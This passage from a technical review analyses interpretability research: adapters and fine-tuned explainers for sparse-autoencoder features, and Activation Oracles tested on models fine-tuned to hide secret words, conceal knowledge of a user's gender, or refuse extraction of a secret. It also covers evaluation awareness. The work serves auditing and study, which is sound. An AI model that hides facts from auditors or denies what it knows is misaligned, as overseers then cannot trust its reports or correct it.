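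On the smaller Llama model, the low-rank adapter tied with the labels on detection, and the simpler adapter scored 0.706, slightly below them. The test may have favoured the labels. Neuronpedia supplied both the labels and the test passages, so the labelling model may have already seen some of those passages. A label written as a summary of passages is also well suited to recognising similar ones. Still, an adapter that had removed a large share of the labels' errors should have scored at least a little higher than the labels on detection, and neither did.

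The abstract of an earlier version of the paper, titled *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues), reported a smaller lead for the adapter at 70B, with 71 percent against 63 percent for the training labels. In the current version, the adapter's figure has hardly changed, but the labels' figure has fallen to 50 percent.

One possible reason is that the earlier version lacked the second round of scoring, so selecting the highest score inflated the repeated label's result through luck. Removing this luck would lower the adapter's score less, because its six candidates really differ. But the published margins of error imply that most labels scored close to 0 or 100 percent, which leaves limited room for luck. By a rough calculation with ten texts per candidate, luck would have added about ten points at most, less than the thirteen-point drop.

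The earlier figure may instead have referred to the label with its paraphrases, which now scores 60.4 percent. In that case, both figures fell by one to three points, and the headline comparison switched from the paraphrases to the copies. The numbers fit this explanation a little better, but the two abstracts aren't enough to confirm it. The adapter's 9.3-point lead over the paraphrases is close to the 8 points in the earlier abstract and is the fairer figure to quote.

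### What choosing among candidates contributes

Scoring the chosen description again removes the benefit of luck, but it keeps the benefit of having varied candidates to choose from. Suppose an interpreter writes a correct description 40 percent of the time and a labelling model 50 percent of the time. If the interpreter's six attempts are independent, at least one of them is correct for

1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95 percent

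of features, and the test will find it. Six copies of the label are still correct for only 50 percent. The less accurate writer wins by a wide margin. Real candidates for the same feature are far from independent, so the true effect is smaller, but it works in the same direction.

Using paraphrases only partly corrects for this. Five rewordings of "The assistant should complete a code snippet" all mean the same thing, whereas the six descriptions of feature 41101 in the capitals experiment ranged from the assistant's behaviour to event handling to a preposition. Six labels written independently from different passages would be a closer match, but Pepper and colleagues did not test this.

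The capitals experiment gives the best available estimate of how much selection adds. At its best single scale, the adapter had a hit rate of 42.8 percent. When the researchers chose the best of six descriptions for each feature and scored it again, the hit rate was 60.7 percent. The automatic labels in the same Goodfire set scored 50.8 percent, and selection could not raise that score because the six candidates for each feature were copies of the same label. With one description per feature, this adapter would have scored 8 points below its labels.

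The comparison isn't exact, because the 50.8 percent is an average over the whole held-out set, not just the 1,000 features in the experiment, and the single-scale rates are for the adapter trained on capitals. But the ordinary adapter scored almost the same in the matched test with selection, at 61.8 percent, so its single descriptions are unlikely to be much better.

No single-scale rates are available for the 70-billion-parameter model. If selection added the same 18 points there, one description per feature from the low-rank adapter would score about 52 percent, roughly level with the labels' 50.0. Selection could also matter more at that size, since choosing among paraphrases raised the labels' score by 10.4 points at 70B and by only 5.3 on the smaller model's Goodfire features. It is therefore unknown whether the larger adapter is more accurate than its labels when each gets one attempt.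 The researchers could test this by fixing one scale in advance and scoring the descriptions the adapter writes at that scale.

Selection is still a fair method, because anyone who can run the subject model and its autoencoder can test six descriptions and keep the best, and the chosen description does activate the feature more often. Selection needs about 60 short texts per feature. But the extra accuracy comes from measuring the feature's activity, and a labelling model that wrote six different labels could benefit from the same measurements. In a summary for lay readers, Pepper and colleagues make the more modest claim that the adapter "sometimes" describes a pattern more accurately than its training examples did.

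The retrieval results on Wikipedia topics need more caution. The abstract reports that the adapter identified 94 percent of topics, but this counts a topic as identified if any one of six descriptions led to it. Nobody could pick out the successful description without already knowing the topic. Without the six attempts, the figure is the 82.9 percent given above.

### Does averaging explain the gain?

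Some of the results fit Pepper and colleagues' analogy with a regression line. Adapters trained on more Goodfire labels scored higher, with diminishing returns after 20,000 to 30,000 labels. In regression, the share of random error that remains is p/n, the number of parameters divided by the number of labels. For the simplest adapter, which has 4,097 parameters, that share would fall from 0.41 with 10,000 labels to 0.20 with 20,000 and 0.10 with 40,000. This is weak support for the analogy, because most kinds of learning show diminishing returns.

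Feature 41101 fits better, since the adapter could have learned about event handling from the more specific labels of similar features.

Other results are harder to explain by averaging. The full-rank adapter on Gemma had 12.8 million parameters, enough to memorise mistakes in the labels, yet its hit rate was 37.0 percent, against 32.6 percent for the repeated label. Choosing among six varied descriptions could easily account for this difference.

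An adapter trained on Goodfire labels reached a hit rate of 47.6 percent on Llama Scope features, slightly but significantly higher than the 46.1 percent of the adapter trained on Llama Scope's own labels. The Goodfire adapter wasn't trained on those labels, so it can't have averaged out their errors. Pepper and colleagues suggest that the Goodfire labels may be more accurate, or may better suit a model trained to follow instructions. Either way, averaging did not remove the effect of the training labels' quality.

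The adapter trained on Wikipedia topics, which beat the Llama Scope labels on hit rate, also scored 47.0 percent on the Goodfire features, not far below the labels' 50.8. Much of what an adapter learns seems to be how to present a vector so that the frozen model can describe it, and accurate labels for a different kind of vector can apparently teach this almost as well. But on Gemma's features, the three adapters trained on Wikipedia topics scored between 16.5 and 26.1 percent, below the untrained model's 28.5.

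The frozen model's ability also matters. Pepper and colleagues trained full-rank adapters on topic vectors from four Qwen models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. For held-out topics, the right topic was among the 100 closest matches 74 percent of the time with the smallest model and 85 percent with the largest. When each model instead described the topics directly, without naming them, the score rose only from 93 to 98 percent and had almost stopped growing by 14 billion parameters. The larger models, or their adapters, were therefore better at getting the topic out of the vector, and the gain didn't come only from knowing more about the topics. There is no particular reason to expect this from an averaging effect, since the topics and labels were the same at every size.

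Averaging probably helps in some cases, but these experiments don't show how much. They are better evidence that training gives the frozen model a vector it can describe, and that selection then picks the descriptions that work.

### From features to two-step reasoning

Pepper and colleagues also tried their adapters on whole activations, using questions with a hidden intermediate step. One example is completing "The author of the novel *The Republic* was born in the city of". Llama-3.1-8B immediately answers "Athens". If it does so by first identifying the author, "Plato" should be present somewhere in its activations, although the name appears in neither the question nor the answer.

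They sampled 500 questions that the model could answer immediately and whose intermediate step it could also get right. For each question they generated about 6,400 descriptions, ten at every layer and token, and counted the question as a success if any description contained the intermediate name.

| Adapter | Questions with the name in at least one description |
|---|---|
| α and b, trained on Wikipedia topics | 455 of 500 (91.0%) |
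| α and b, trained on Llama Scope labels | 332 of 500 (66.4%) |
| none | 282 of 500 (56.4%) |

Requiring only one success in about 6,400 attempts is a lenient standard. Among the questions where both the Wikipedia-trained adapter and the untrained model succeeded, the name appeared in 4.26 percent of the adapter's descriptions and 0.38 percent of the untrained model's. The adapter was much more reliable, but a reader who didn't know the answer would still have to pick the name out from thousands of other descriptions. The reader has no test for choosing which description to keep, because a whole activation has no single feature whose activity could confirm a description.

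The interpreter could also have supplied the name, since its later layers could add an author to a vector that contains only a book's title. This is a concern in the project page's example, a question about the native country of the author of *Twenty Love Poems and a Song of Despair*. At layers 6 and 7, nine of the adapter's ten descriptions name Pablo Neruda at the last token of "Poems", before the prompt has mentioned anyone's birth. The subject model may have computed the author's name by then, or the vector may contain only the recognisable start of a famous title.

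A comparison with linear probes makes the second explanation less likely for many of the questions. These probes are simple trained functions that convert an activation into a text embedding, and they have no later layers that could add facts. At their best layer, they identified the intermediate name for 67.0 percent of questions, compared with 73.0 percent for the adapter at its best layer. Over all layers and tokens, the figures were 85.6 percent for the probes and 91.0 percent for the adapter. Most of the names the adapter found therefore seem to be recoverable from the activations with little further processing, although a probe could also have learned to associate titles with their authors.

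The adapter trained on feature labels was much less successful because many of its descriptions only named the current token. Many sparse-autoencoder features respond to particular words, so the adapter learned to do this from their labels. The other adapter learned from the Wikipedia labels to ignore individual words and name the topic.

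## Fine-tuning an explainer on labels and on measured outcomes

Pepper and colleagues' adapter leaves the language model unchanged, and much of its lead over the labels came from choosing the best of six descriptions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself. On held-out features, their explainer's simulator score (the correlation between predicted and real activity, times 100) averaged 45.1, compared with 43.3 for the features' own labels. Selection probably played no part in this lead, because Li and colleagues mention choosing among several descriptions only for an untrained baseline. But the lead is small, and the simulator was trained on labels of the same kind.

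### The training data and the baselines

The explainer learned to write the Neuronpedia labels of Llama Scope features from each feature's vector and a question about what the feature responds to at a particular layer. Neuronpedia had no features for layer 3, so the 1,550 test features come from the other 31 layers. Li and colleagues report that 1,024 features per layer is 0.8 percent of the training data, which implies that the full training set has about four million labels.

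The layer number in the question had little effect on the descriptions. When the researchers removed it, 77 percent of the first ten tokens of each description stayed the same, and when they gave a wrong number, 75 percent did. The researchers suggest that features from different layers occupy roughly similar spaces. If so, a held-out feature may have similar features in neighbouring layers, each with its own label, and an explainer could average out the random errors in those labels.

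The table compares seven trained explainers with two baselines. One is a lookup that returns the label of the nearest training feature. The other is SelfIE with an untrained Llama, for which the table shows the best result from five scales. The last column gives simulator scores for whole activations, which have no labels.

| Source of the description | Agreement with the label | Simulator score | Simulator score, whole activations |
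|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a few extra weights trained | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Untrained Llama, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 |
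| Label of the nearest training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 |
| The feature's own label | 100 | 43.3 | – |

Of the two baselines, the lookup agrees with the labels much more often because it returns only real labels, but the untrained model's descriptions predict the features' activity better.

### A lead of 1.8 points

Li and colleagues call the lead over the labels significant. The two averages have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so if the scores were unrelated, the lead would be

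1.8 / √(0.7² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.7 standard errors,

which is below the usual threshold. But both scores come from the same features, so a paired test applies. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the lead would be 2.4 standard errors. It is therefore probably not an accident of which features were in the test.

The explainer's small average advantage hardly matters for any one feature, though. With 1,550 features, standard errors of this size imply that scores have a standard deviation of about 30 points across features. If the differences follow a normal distribution and the correlation is again 0.5, the explainer would score higher than the label on about 52 features in 100 and lower on the other 48.

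Training an explainer on noisy labels does not guarantee that it will be more accurate than the labels. Three of the seven trained explainers scored below them: the instruction-tuned Llama (42.7), Qwen (40.6) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama with a random projection (39.5). Only the first of these shortfalls is within the margin of error. All seven explainers learned from labels of the same kind, so they had the same random errors to average out. Qwen may have averaged out some of these errors but lost more accuracy by misreading the vectors.

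The instruction-tuned Llama also had the highest agreement with the labels, although its lead over the other 8-billion-parameter Llamas was within the margin of error. Someone choosing an explainer by agreement alone could have picked one that scored below its labels.

### Whether the simulator was independent

The simulator that scored the descriptions is a language model that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on Neuronpedia labels paired with passages of web text on which the features were active. This training could have biased the comparison in either direction.

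If the simulator's training data included the test features, its scores would be biased towards the labels. Suppose it had been trained on the river feature's label, "German place names", together with passages in which the feature was active on "Rhine" and "Nile". It could then learn that this phrase stands for rivers, and the wrong label would get a good score. The explainer's true lead over the labels would then be larger than 1.8 points.

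Familiar wording could raise the explainer's scores. The simulator learned from training what activity usually goes with common phrases, and the explainer tends to write such phrases because it was trained on the same labels. An accurate label with unusual wording could score lower only because the simulator's training included nothing like it.

Errors repeated throughout the collection would be harder to notice. If Neuronpedia's labels named a country for every geographical feature, the simulator would learn to treat "Germany" as a reference to rivers, lakes and mountains. The label and an explainer that copied the error would then both score well, and a correct description might score no higher. The untrained model would also be at a disadvantage because it never learned the labels' conventions.

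The simulator is based on the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, according to the model card published by Transluce, the research organisation where Li works. There is no sign that this gave Llama explainers a large advantage, though a simulator might work better with descriptions from its own family of models. The explainer based on that same model scored lowest of the four 8-billion-parameter Llamas.

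A simulator so closely related to the subject model may also be able to guess which tokens are likely to be active without using the description. Chen's small trained scorer could do much of its scoring this way. Such guessing would raise every score and shrink the differences between good and bad descriptions. Chen's shuffling check would measure how much of the 43.3 points any description would get.

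EleutherAI adds that simulation favours broad descriptions. For the "don't stop" feature, a simulator could mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation. An explainer that has learned to give the most common label for a kind of feature may well write broader descriptions than the original labels, so some of its lead could come from breadth.

We can't add up these biases from published results, and any of them could plausibly be as large as 1.8 points. The simplest remedy would be to score the same 1,550 pairs of descriptions by both detection and generation, using judges never trained on Neuronpedia's labels.

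### One hundred descriptions that scored zero

Li and colleagues assigned a cause to each of the 100 descriptions they examined after the judge had scored them zero.

| Cause | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The label was ambiguous, partly wrong or entirely wrong | 43.5% |
| The explainer was wrong | 27% |
| The feature was active too rarely to characterise | 18% |
| The judge missed a match | 11% |

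They attribute only 27 percent of cases to genuine errors by the explainer. However, they also class the rare features, which have an activation rate below 0.001 percent, as more excusable explainer errors. Including those, the explainer was at fault in 45 percent of cases, about as often as the labels. A faulty label also doesn't mean that the explainer's description was right. The paper says the explainer gave a better description "in some cases" but doesn't give a count.

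We can't estimate how often labels are wrong in general from this sample, because it contains only cases of complete disagreement, in which the label, the explainer or the judge must have made a mistake. We can set a rough upper limit on how many features have faulty labels of this kind. If the average agreement is 76.2 percent and the highest possible score is 100, at most 23.8 percent of the test features can have scored zero. If 43.5 percent of those had faulty labels, they would make up at most about 10 percent of all the test features.

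That limit excludes every label error the explainer copied, because the judge gives those descriptions a high score. So the analysis is good evidence that agreement scores understate the explainer's accuracy on some features, but it can't detect the systematic errors that training is most likely to preserve. To detect those, a rater would need to compare both descriptions against the active passages for a random sample of all 1,550 features, without knowing which description was the label.

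### Privileged access

Li and colleagues propose that privileged access explains the differences between explainers. They hypothesize that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than another model trained for the same task. "Its own" is slightly loose, because the subject model stays fixed and a fine-tuned copy of it does the explaining.

Their best evidence is about converting vectors from one model's space to another's. Suppose the direction for river names is (1, 0, 0) in Llama and (0, 0, 1) in Qwen. A copy of Llama can use the vector as it is, but Qwen has to learn to convert it. The researchers therefore gave Qwen and the 70-billion-parameter Llama a projection, a matrix for each layer that converts the subject's vectors into the explainer's space. The projection started with random values and was trained on the labels along with the rest of the explainer.

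For the 70-billion-parameter model, they also tried aligning the two spaces first. They ran both models on ordinary text and adjusted each projection Π to minimise

‖h_explainer − Π h_subject‖,

where the two h's are the models' activations at matching places. This step uses no labels. It raised the simulator score from 39.5 to 45.2, level with the subject model's own 45.1. On whole activations the score rose from 12.6 to 33.8, still well below 49.7.

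So most of the larger model's disadvantage in describing features disappeared once it received the vectors in a form it could use. Llama-3-8B, a separate model with nearly the same training as Llama-3.1-8B, did as well as the subject model without any projection. Qwen had only the random start, so the comparison doesn't show how well it could have done. *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a 2026 critique, argues that a model works in its own representational space by construction, whereas a different model needs extra alignment. On this view, the subject model's advantage is real but follows from the architecture and isn't evidence of introspection in the psychological sense.

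Results on Gemma-2-9B also suggest that whether the explainer is a copy of the subject model is not the most important factor. A copy of Gemma agreed with the labels 43.5 percent of the time and a Llama explainer 34.5 percent, but the instruction-tuned version of Gemma reached 57.1 percent. It was similar enough to the subject to read the vectors and apparently better at the task. These scores measure only agreement with the labels, so they don't show whether any of the Gemma explainers was more accurate than its labels.

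An explainer that shares a space with the subject needs fewer labels. With 1,024 labels per layer, or about 32,000 in total, the copy of Llama reached 80 percent of its final simulator score (about 36 points). Qwen reached 24 percent of its own final score (about 10 points), and the lookup reached 56 percent of its own (about 19 points). This supports the researchers' claim that the Llama explainer needs roughly a hundredth as much data as the lookup to reach a comparable score.

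With 32,000 training labels, the explainer scored 36, well below the labels' own 43.3 and almost the same as the untrained model with the best of five scales. It outscored its labels only when trained on much more data. It may have needed many related labels to average out their errors, or it may just have needed more training to learn to read vectors.

### Answers measured by experiment

Label noise cannot explain mistakes on two other tasks, because a program found the right answers by running the subject model again.

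One task uses activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces some of a model's activations on one prompt with activations from another. The subject model reads "Paris is the capital of" and chooses from a short list that includes France and Italy. The experimenter takes activations from "Rome is the capital of", averages them over a block of eight or nine layers, and inserts the average at one token of the Paris prompt. The explainer receives the text, the inserted vector and its location, and predicts whether the subject's answer will change and what the answer will be.

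In the other task, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the explainer has to predict what the subject would answer if the hint were removed. The explainer's prompt contains only text, with no injected vector.

Li and colleagues report these results with Qwen3-8B as the subject. An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right. The F1 columns measure only how well the explainer predicted whether the answer would change, averaged over the changed and unchanged cases.

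| Explainer | Patching, exact match | Patching, F1 | Hints, exact match | Hints, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 | 8.9% | 44.4 |

When a Llama model was both subject and explainer, exact match was 48.6 percent for patching and 63.8 percent for hints. An earlier version of the paper reported much lower figures for hints (62.7 percent for Qwen and 18.2 percent for Llama), so the hint results seem sensitive to experimental details.

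Training made the explainer much more accurate. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on two thirds of the test questions, but the untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. Even after training, the explainer was wrong about more than a third of the patching experiments, and its labels contained no mistakes that could explain these errors.

The explainer's ability to work out what the subject would do remains a limit. In the hint task, a copy of Qwen can find Qwen's likely answer by answering the question itself, but Llama has to predict Qwen's answer, even on questions Qwen gets wrong. The two explainers scored 25 points apart, although they learned from the same correct labels. In the patching task, even a copy of the subject can't just answer the question, because it has to predict the effect of a change inside the network. The explainer also receives the inserted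 vector at its first layer, although the experiment may have inserted it in the middle of the subject.

The amount of data is another limit. The hint task had about 12,600 training examples, compared with millions of feature labels. Some outcomes may also be hard to predict with any amount of data. If the subject is almost equally likely to answer France or Italy, a tiny change in its activations can determine the answer.

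Correct labels don't ensure that the explainer uses the vector, either. Li and colleagues balanced the patching data to prevent shortcuts, but their published counts for the Llama subject show that strong patterns remained. Inserting an activation at the last token of the name ("Paris") changed the answer in 449 of 478 test cases in the first eight layers, and in 21 of 77 in the last eight. A rule that predicted whether the answer changed from only the type of token and the block of layers, by choosing the more common outcome in the training data, would be right in 82 percent of the test cases. The rule could not predict the new answer, and the explainer may not have relied on it. But its accuracy makes the F1 of 80.2 for Qwen less impressive, even though that score comes from a different subject.

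### Follow-up work in 2026

Later studies have mostly tested privileged access, and none of those discussed here repeats the comparison between an explainer and its feature labels.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how a model's behaviour would change under different conditions. Each learned to predict both itself and the other model from identical data. Training improved their predictions considerably, but each model predicted the other as well as that model predicted itself. Perhaps this task requires only general facts about a model's behaviour, while the hint task depends on the model's answers to particular questions.

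*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's written explanations of its own answers helped an outside predictor more than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from the model having seen its own reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning first, also had it. However, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a study in which models predicted their own sampling temperature no better than they predicted other models' temperatures.

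The follow-up closest to our question is *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers. It studies what happens when training on explanations also changes the model's behaviour. Suppose Qwen originally answers A with a hint and B without it, so the training label is that removing the hint would change the answer to B. By the end of training, the model may answer B in both cases, and the label is then no longer correct.

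To keep the behaviour from drifting too far, they minimised

L = explanation loss + λ × KL(original behaviour ‖ current behaviour),

where λ sets the strength of the second term. On held-out questions, the trained model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than the behaviour its labels described. Where the two conflicted, it sided with its current behaviour 79 percent of the time on questions with hints, 82 percent on moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63 percent on whether it would refuse a request.

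The explanations are clearly more accurate than the labels they came from, and the accuracy test doesn't depend on those labels, since the researchers measured the model's current behaviour directly. Because the labels were correct for the original model, a simpler explanation than averaging is that most of them agreed with what the current model would do, so the model learned to work out its own answer and report it. Activation patching supports this, because changes inside the model that shifted its answer also shifted its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across layers and tokens. Without the second term in the loss, the correlation was 0.53 and the explanations fitted the original behaviour better.

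Guo and colleagues found that the effect appeared once λ reached about 0.005, and that labels from a similar model could also produce it. They propose that the labels have to stay close to the model's current behaviour throughout training, although their tests with different learning rates gave some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. The result also depends on the explainer being the model it describes. An explainer for a sparse-autoencoder feature can't find the right description by answering a question as it normally would, so it has no equally direct way to correct a wrong label.

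## Testing an interpreter on facts planted in the model

Researchers can check a feature description against the feature's activity, but a whole activation has no single activity to measure. So they usually create a known answer by fine-tuning a subject model to hold a secret word, a goal or a habit. They keep that fact out of the interpreter's training, then ask the interpreter for it.

This test can show whether an interpreter reads activations correctly where its training answers didn't help, and it can reveal what the interpreter misses because of those answers. The test doesn't compare the interpreter's accuracy with that of its automatic labels, because the planted facts have no such labels.

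### Planting a secret word

A common version is a guessing game that Cywiński and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has four steps:

1. Train the interpreter on activations from the original subject model.
2. Choose a word, such as "leaf", and fine-tune a copy of the subject model to give hints about it without ever writing it.
3. Send the copy a prompt that doesn't mention the word, such as "Hint me", and collect its activations.
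4. Inject the activations into the interpreter's prompt, ask "What is the secret word in this text?", and check whether the answer contains "leaf".

A right answer alone proves little, because an interpreter that always answered "leaf" would also get it right when the secret was "leaf". The experimenter therefore has to ask the same question about the unmodified model and about copies with other secrets. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) ran the game with 20 words on four interpreters. They used 100 different prompts and three wordings of the question, for a total of 6,000 questions per interpreter. An interpreter that ignored the activations would give the same answer for all 20 copies, so it could be right at most one time in 20.

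The order of the options can also matter in either-or questions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an interpreter whether the subject model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then swapping the two options in case the interpreter favours whichever came last.

The interpreter may fail because the fine-tuning did not store the fact in the copy in a readable form. The usual check is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the fact from the copy's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained probes on copies that each held one of five secret words. The probes picked the right word more than 98 percent of the time, even when the copies were answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?". But the training and test activations came from the same copies, so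 the probes may have learned to recognise each copy instead of its word. A stricter check would train the probes on some copies and test them on others that hide the same words.

### Activation Oracles

Much of the work on planted facts uses Activation Oracles, the question-answering interpreters from Karvonen and colleagues. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the subject's activation, the oracle continues with

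h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

The second term has the direction of v and the length of h. This avoids the sensitivity to scale that troubles untrained methods, though it also discards the length of v. The training data had three parts:

| Task | Examples | Where the right answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| predict the words before or after the activations | 600,000 | the text itself (half web pages, half chats) |
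| yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive | 336,000 | seven existing datasets |
| questions about the instructions given to a chatbot | 64,000 | a language model that had the instructions |

In every row, the answer comes from text, so the oracle never practised finding a fact stored only in a model's weights.

The oracles still found some of these facts. For 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B with secret words, the oracle named the right word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Other copies had learned to tailor their answers to the user's gender while denying that they knew it, and the oracle identified the gender correctly 97 percent of the time. It also recovered 59 percent of the hidden instructions given to a Llama model in code, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier method. On one of the three tasks, the oracle did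 worse than a prompting trick in which the experimenter writes the start of a confession, such as "The secret is", and lets the subject model continue.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested the oracles on six models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips for extreme sports. An agent received the oracle's descriptions of how each model's activations had changed, questioned the model and proposed an explanation. Its explanations averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for naming the topic without noticing that the advice was bad. An earlier method did equally well. However, five of the six models rarely misbehaved outside their topic, so the agent had little else to find.

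The weakest results came from questions about 100 invented people. The researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of these people, with the facts shuffled so that a name gave no clue to someone's country or favourite food. They then gave the oracles activations from a prompt that contained only a name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with about 5 percent for untrained models. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent.

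The fine-tuned models themselves correctly answered more than 80 percent of open questions about these people, but only about 55 percent of yes-or-no questions on the same facts, barely better than guessing. If a model can answer questions about a fact in one format but not another, its activations may not represent that fact clearly. The oracles' low scores may therefore be due as much to how the facts were planted as to the oracles themselves.

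In a side experiment, Karvonen and colleagues added feature labels to the training data. They labelled sparse-autoencoder features of Qwen3-8B, kept the roughly 45,000 labels with detection scores above 80 percent, and turned each label into four yes-or-no questions. The oracle also learned to predict the passages on which features are most active. It became much better at describing features but did not surpass the baseline set by GPT-5 mini, the model used in their labelling pipeline.

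This is only weak evidence against the idea that interpreters generally outscore their labels, because the paper gives no scores for the comparison and the oracle was not trained to write labels. Li and colleagues' explainer also scored below its labels when it was trained on only about 32,000 of them.

### Vague answers and wrong answers

In March 2026, a group of practitioners reported that the released oracles were hard to use for safety work. They questioned the oracles for Qwen3 models about the subject model's reasoning, and about half of 77 answers were too general to check. When the subject model was about to solve an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting 10 or 12, even when the answer was −8369.

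The oracle was also poor at detecting when the subject changed its answer to please the user. Given one such case and one ordinary case, it ranked them correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This test used only 20 prompts.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* attributes much of the poor result to the scoring. Oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, so their accuracy looks like chance. But they still give "Yes" a higher probability when it is the right answer. On a similar task, the original oracle was 50 percent accurate but ranked 83 percent of pairs correctly. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, because the practitioners' 60 percent already measured ranking.

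Taken together, the same paper's changes to training raised the oracles' chance-adjusted score on the paper's own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435. After further training on narrow tasks, the oracles matched linear probes but never clearly outperformed them.

Torrielli and colleagues measured how often oracles get the secret word wrong, and whether any signal could warn the user when they do. They compared free answers with a forced choice, in which they calculated the probability of each of the 20 words and took the most probable one. The last two columns show how often a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50 percent for a useless measure of confidence.

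| Subject model | Right, free answer | Right, forced choice | Confidence stated by the oracle | Agreement among 20 free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 52% | 83% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 40% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 50% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 53% | 89% |

When the oracles answered freely, they were wrong more often than right. In almost all of the wrong answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and instead wrote something like "secret" or "password", or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the oracle picked the right word in the forced choice, so it had information that its written answer didn't show.

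Asking the oracles how confident they were didn't help, and the oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time. Repeating the question was more useful. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports an accuracy of 46.6 percent for single answers in the guessing game. Keeping an answer only if at least 8 of 10 samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3 percent, but left only 19.4 percent of the questions with an answer.

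An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of 20 candidates, so the free answers are the more realistic test. Even those scores may be too high, because for three of the four oracles Torrielli and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best accuracy on the task. An auditor who didn't know the secret could not have chosen the layer that way. On Qwen3.6-27B, accuracy was 41 percent with activations from three quarters of the way through the model, but only 6 percent with activations from halfway through.

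### Training an oracle on the model with the secret

In the experiments so far, the oracles learned from the original model. Bersia and Gaintseva instead trained an oracle on the activations of the fine-tuned model being audited, which made it worse at finding the secret. An auditor might expect such training to help, and *Building Better Activation Oracles* lists training on fine-tuned models among its promising directions.

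The test used five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". For each word, four copies of Qwen3-8B were fine-tuned. Two learned to give hints about the word, and two learned to refuse attempts to extract it. In each pair, one copy trained only on game data, and the other trained on an equal mix of game data and ordinary chat. This made 20 subjects.

They then trained oracles on Karvonen and colleagues' questions and answers, using the same ones for every oracle and changing only the model that supplied the activations. A "leaf oracle", for example, learned from the activations of a subject that hid "leaf".

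For the willing subjects trained only on the game, the table shows how often the oracles named the exact word. The figures are averages over the five words, calculated from the published results for each word.

| What the subject was doing | Oracle trained on the original model | Oracle trained on a subject with another word | Oracle trained on a subject with the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
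| responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| thinking about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| giving a fixed reply, such as "I understand." | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva report the top row as their main result. They describe it as an average over all the situations, but it matches the detailed results only for hints. The averages over all five rows show the same pattern, at 64, 35 and 14 percent. If close guesses such as "tree" for "leaf" also count, the main result becomes 99, 86 and 51 percent.

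The last row is a control, because if the oracles had just been biased towards these five words, they would sometimes have output them here too.

Training on any subject with a secret made an oracle worse, and training on a subject with the same word made it worse still. For all five words, the oracle trained on the same word scored lower on hints than each of the other four oracles trained on game-playing subjects. Even the oracles trained on other words almost always failed on the fixed replies, where the text gives no clue, so some of their success with hints may have come from the hints themselves.

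Of the four kinds of subject, the willing ones trained only on the game showed by far the largest drop on hints. When half of the subject's training data was ordinary chat, the figures for hints were 78, 73 and 66 percent. For subjects that learned to refuse and trained only on the game, they were 44, 39 and 37 percent.

### Evidence that the word was still inside the oracle

The oracle trained on the original model could usually name "leaf" from the same subject's activations, so missing information doesn't explain the leaf oracle's failure.

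Bersia and Gaintseva trained probes to identify the subject's word from the oracles' own activations near the last layer. When the oracles were given activations from hints, the probes were right about 93 percent of the time for every oracle, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The probes may also have been recognising the individual subjects, so this result is not conclusive.

The researchers then applied the oracle's final output step to the same activations to see which words the activations favoured. For the oracle trained on the original model, "leaf" had a median rank of 3 among about 152,000 tokens. Its rank was between 15 and 367 for the four oracles trained on other words, and 8,788 for the leaf oracle.

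In a third test, they removed the weights that oracle training had added, but only in one group of layers. Doing this in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the missing word for all five oracles, by a factor of between 1.5 and 3. For the wave oracle, the probability of "wave" rose from 0.13 to 0.37. If training had left the oracle unable to extract the word, removing part of that training should not have raised the word's probability. This is the strongest evidence that the oracle extracted the word and suppressed it, although it rests on 20 sets of activations per word.

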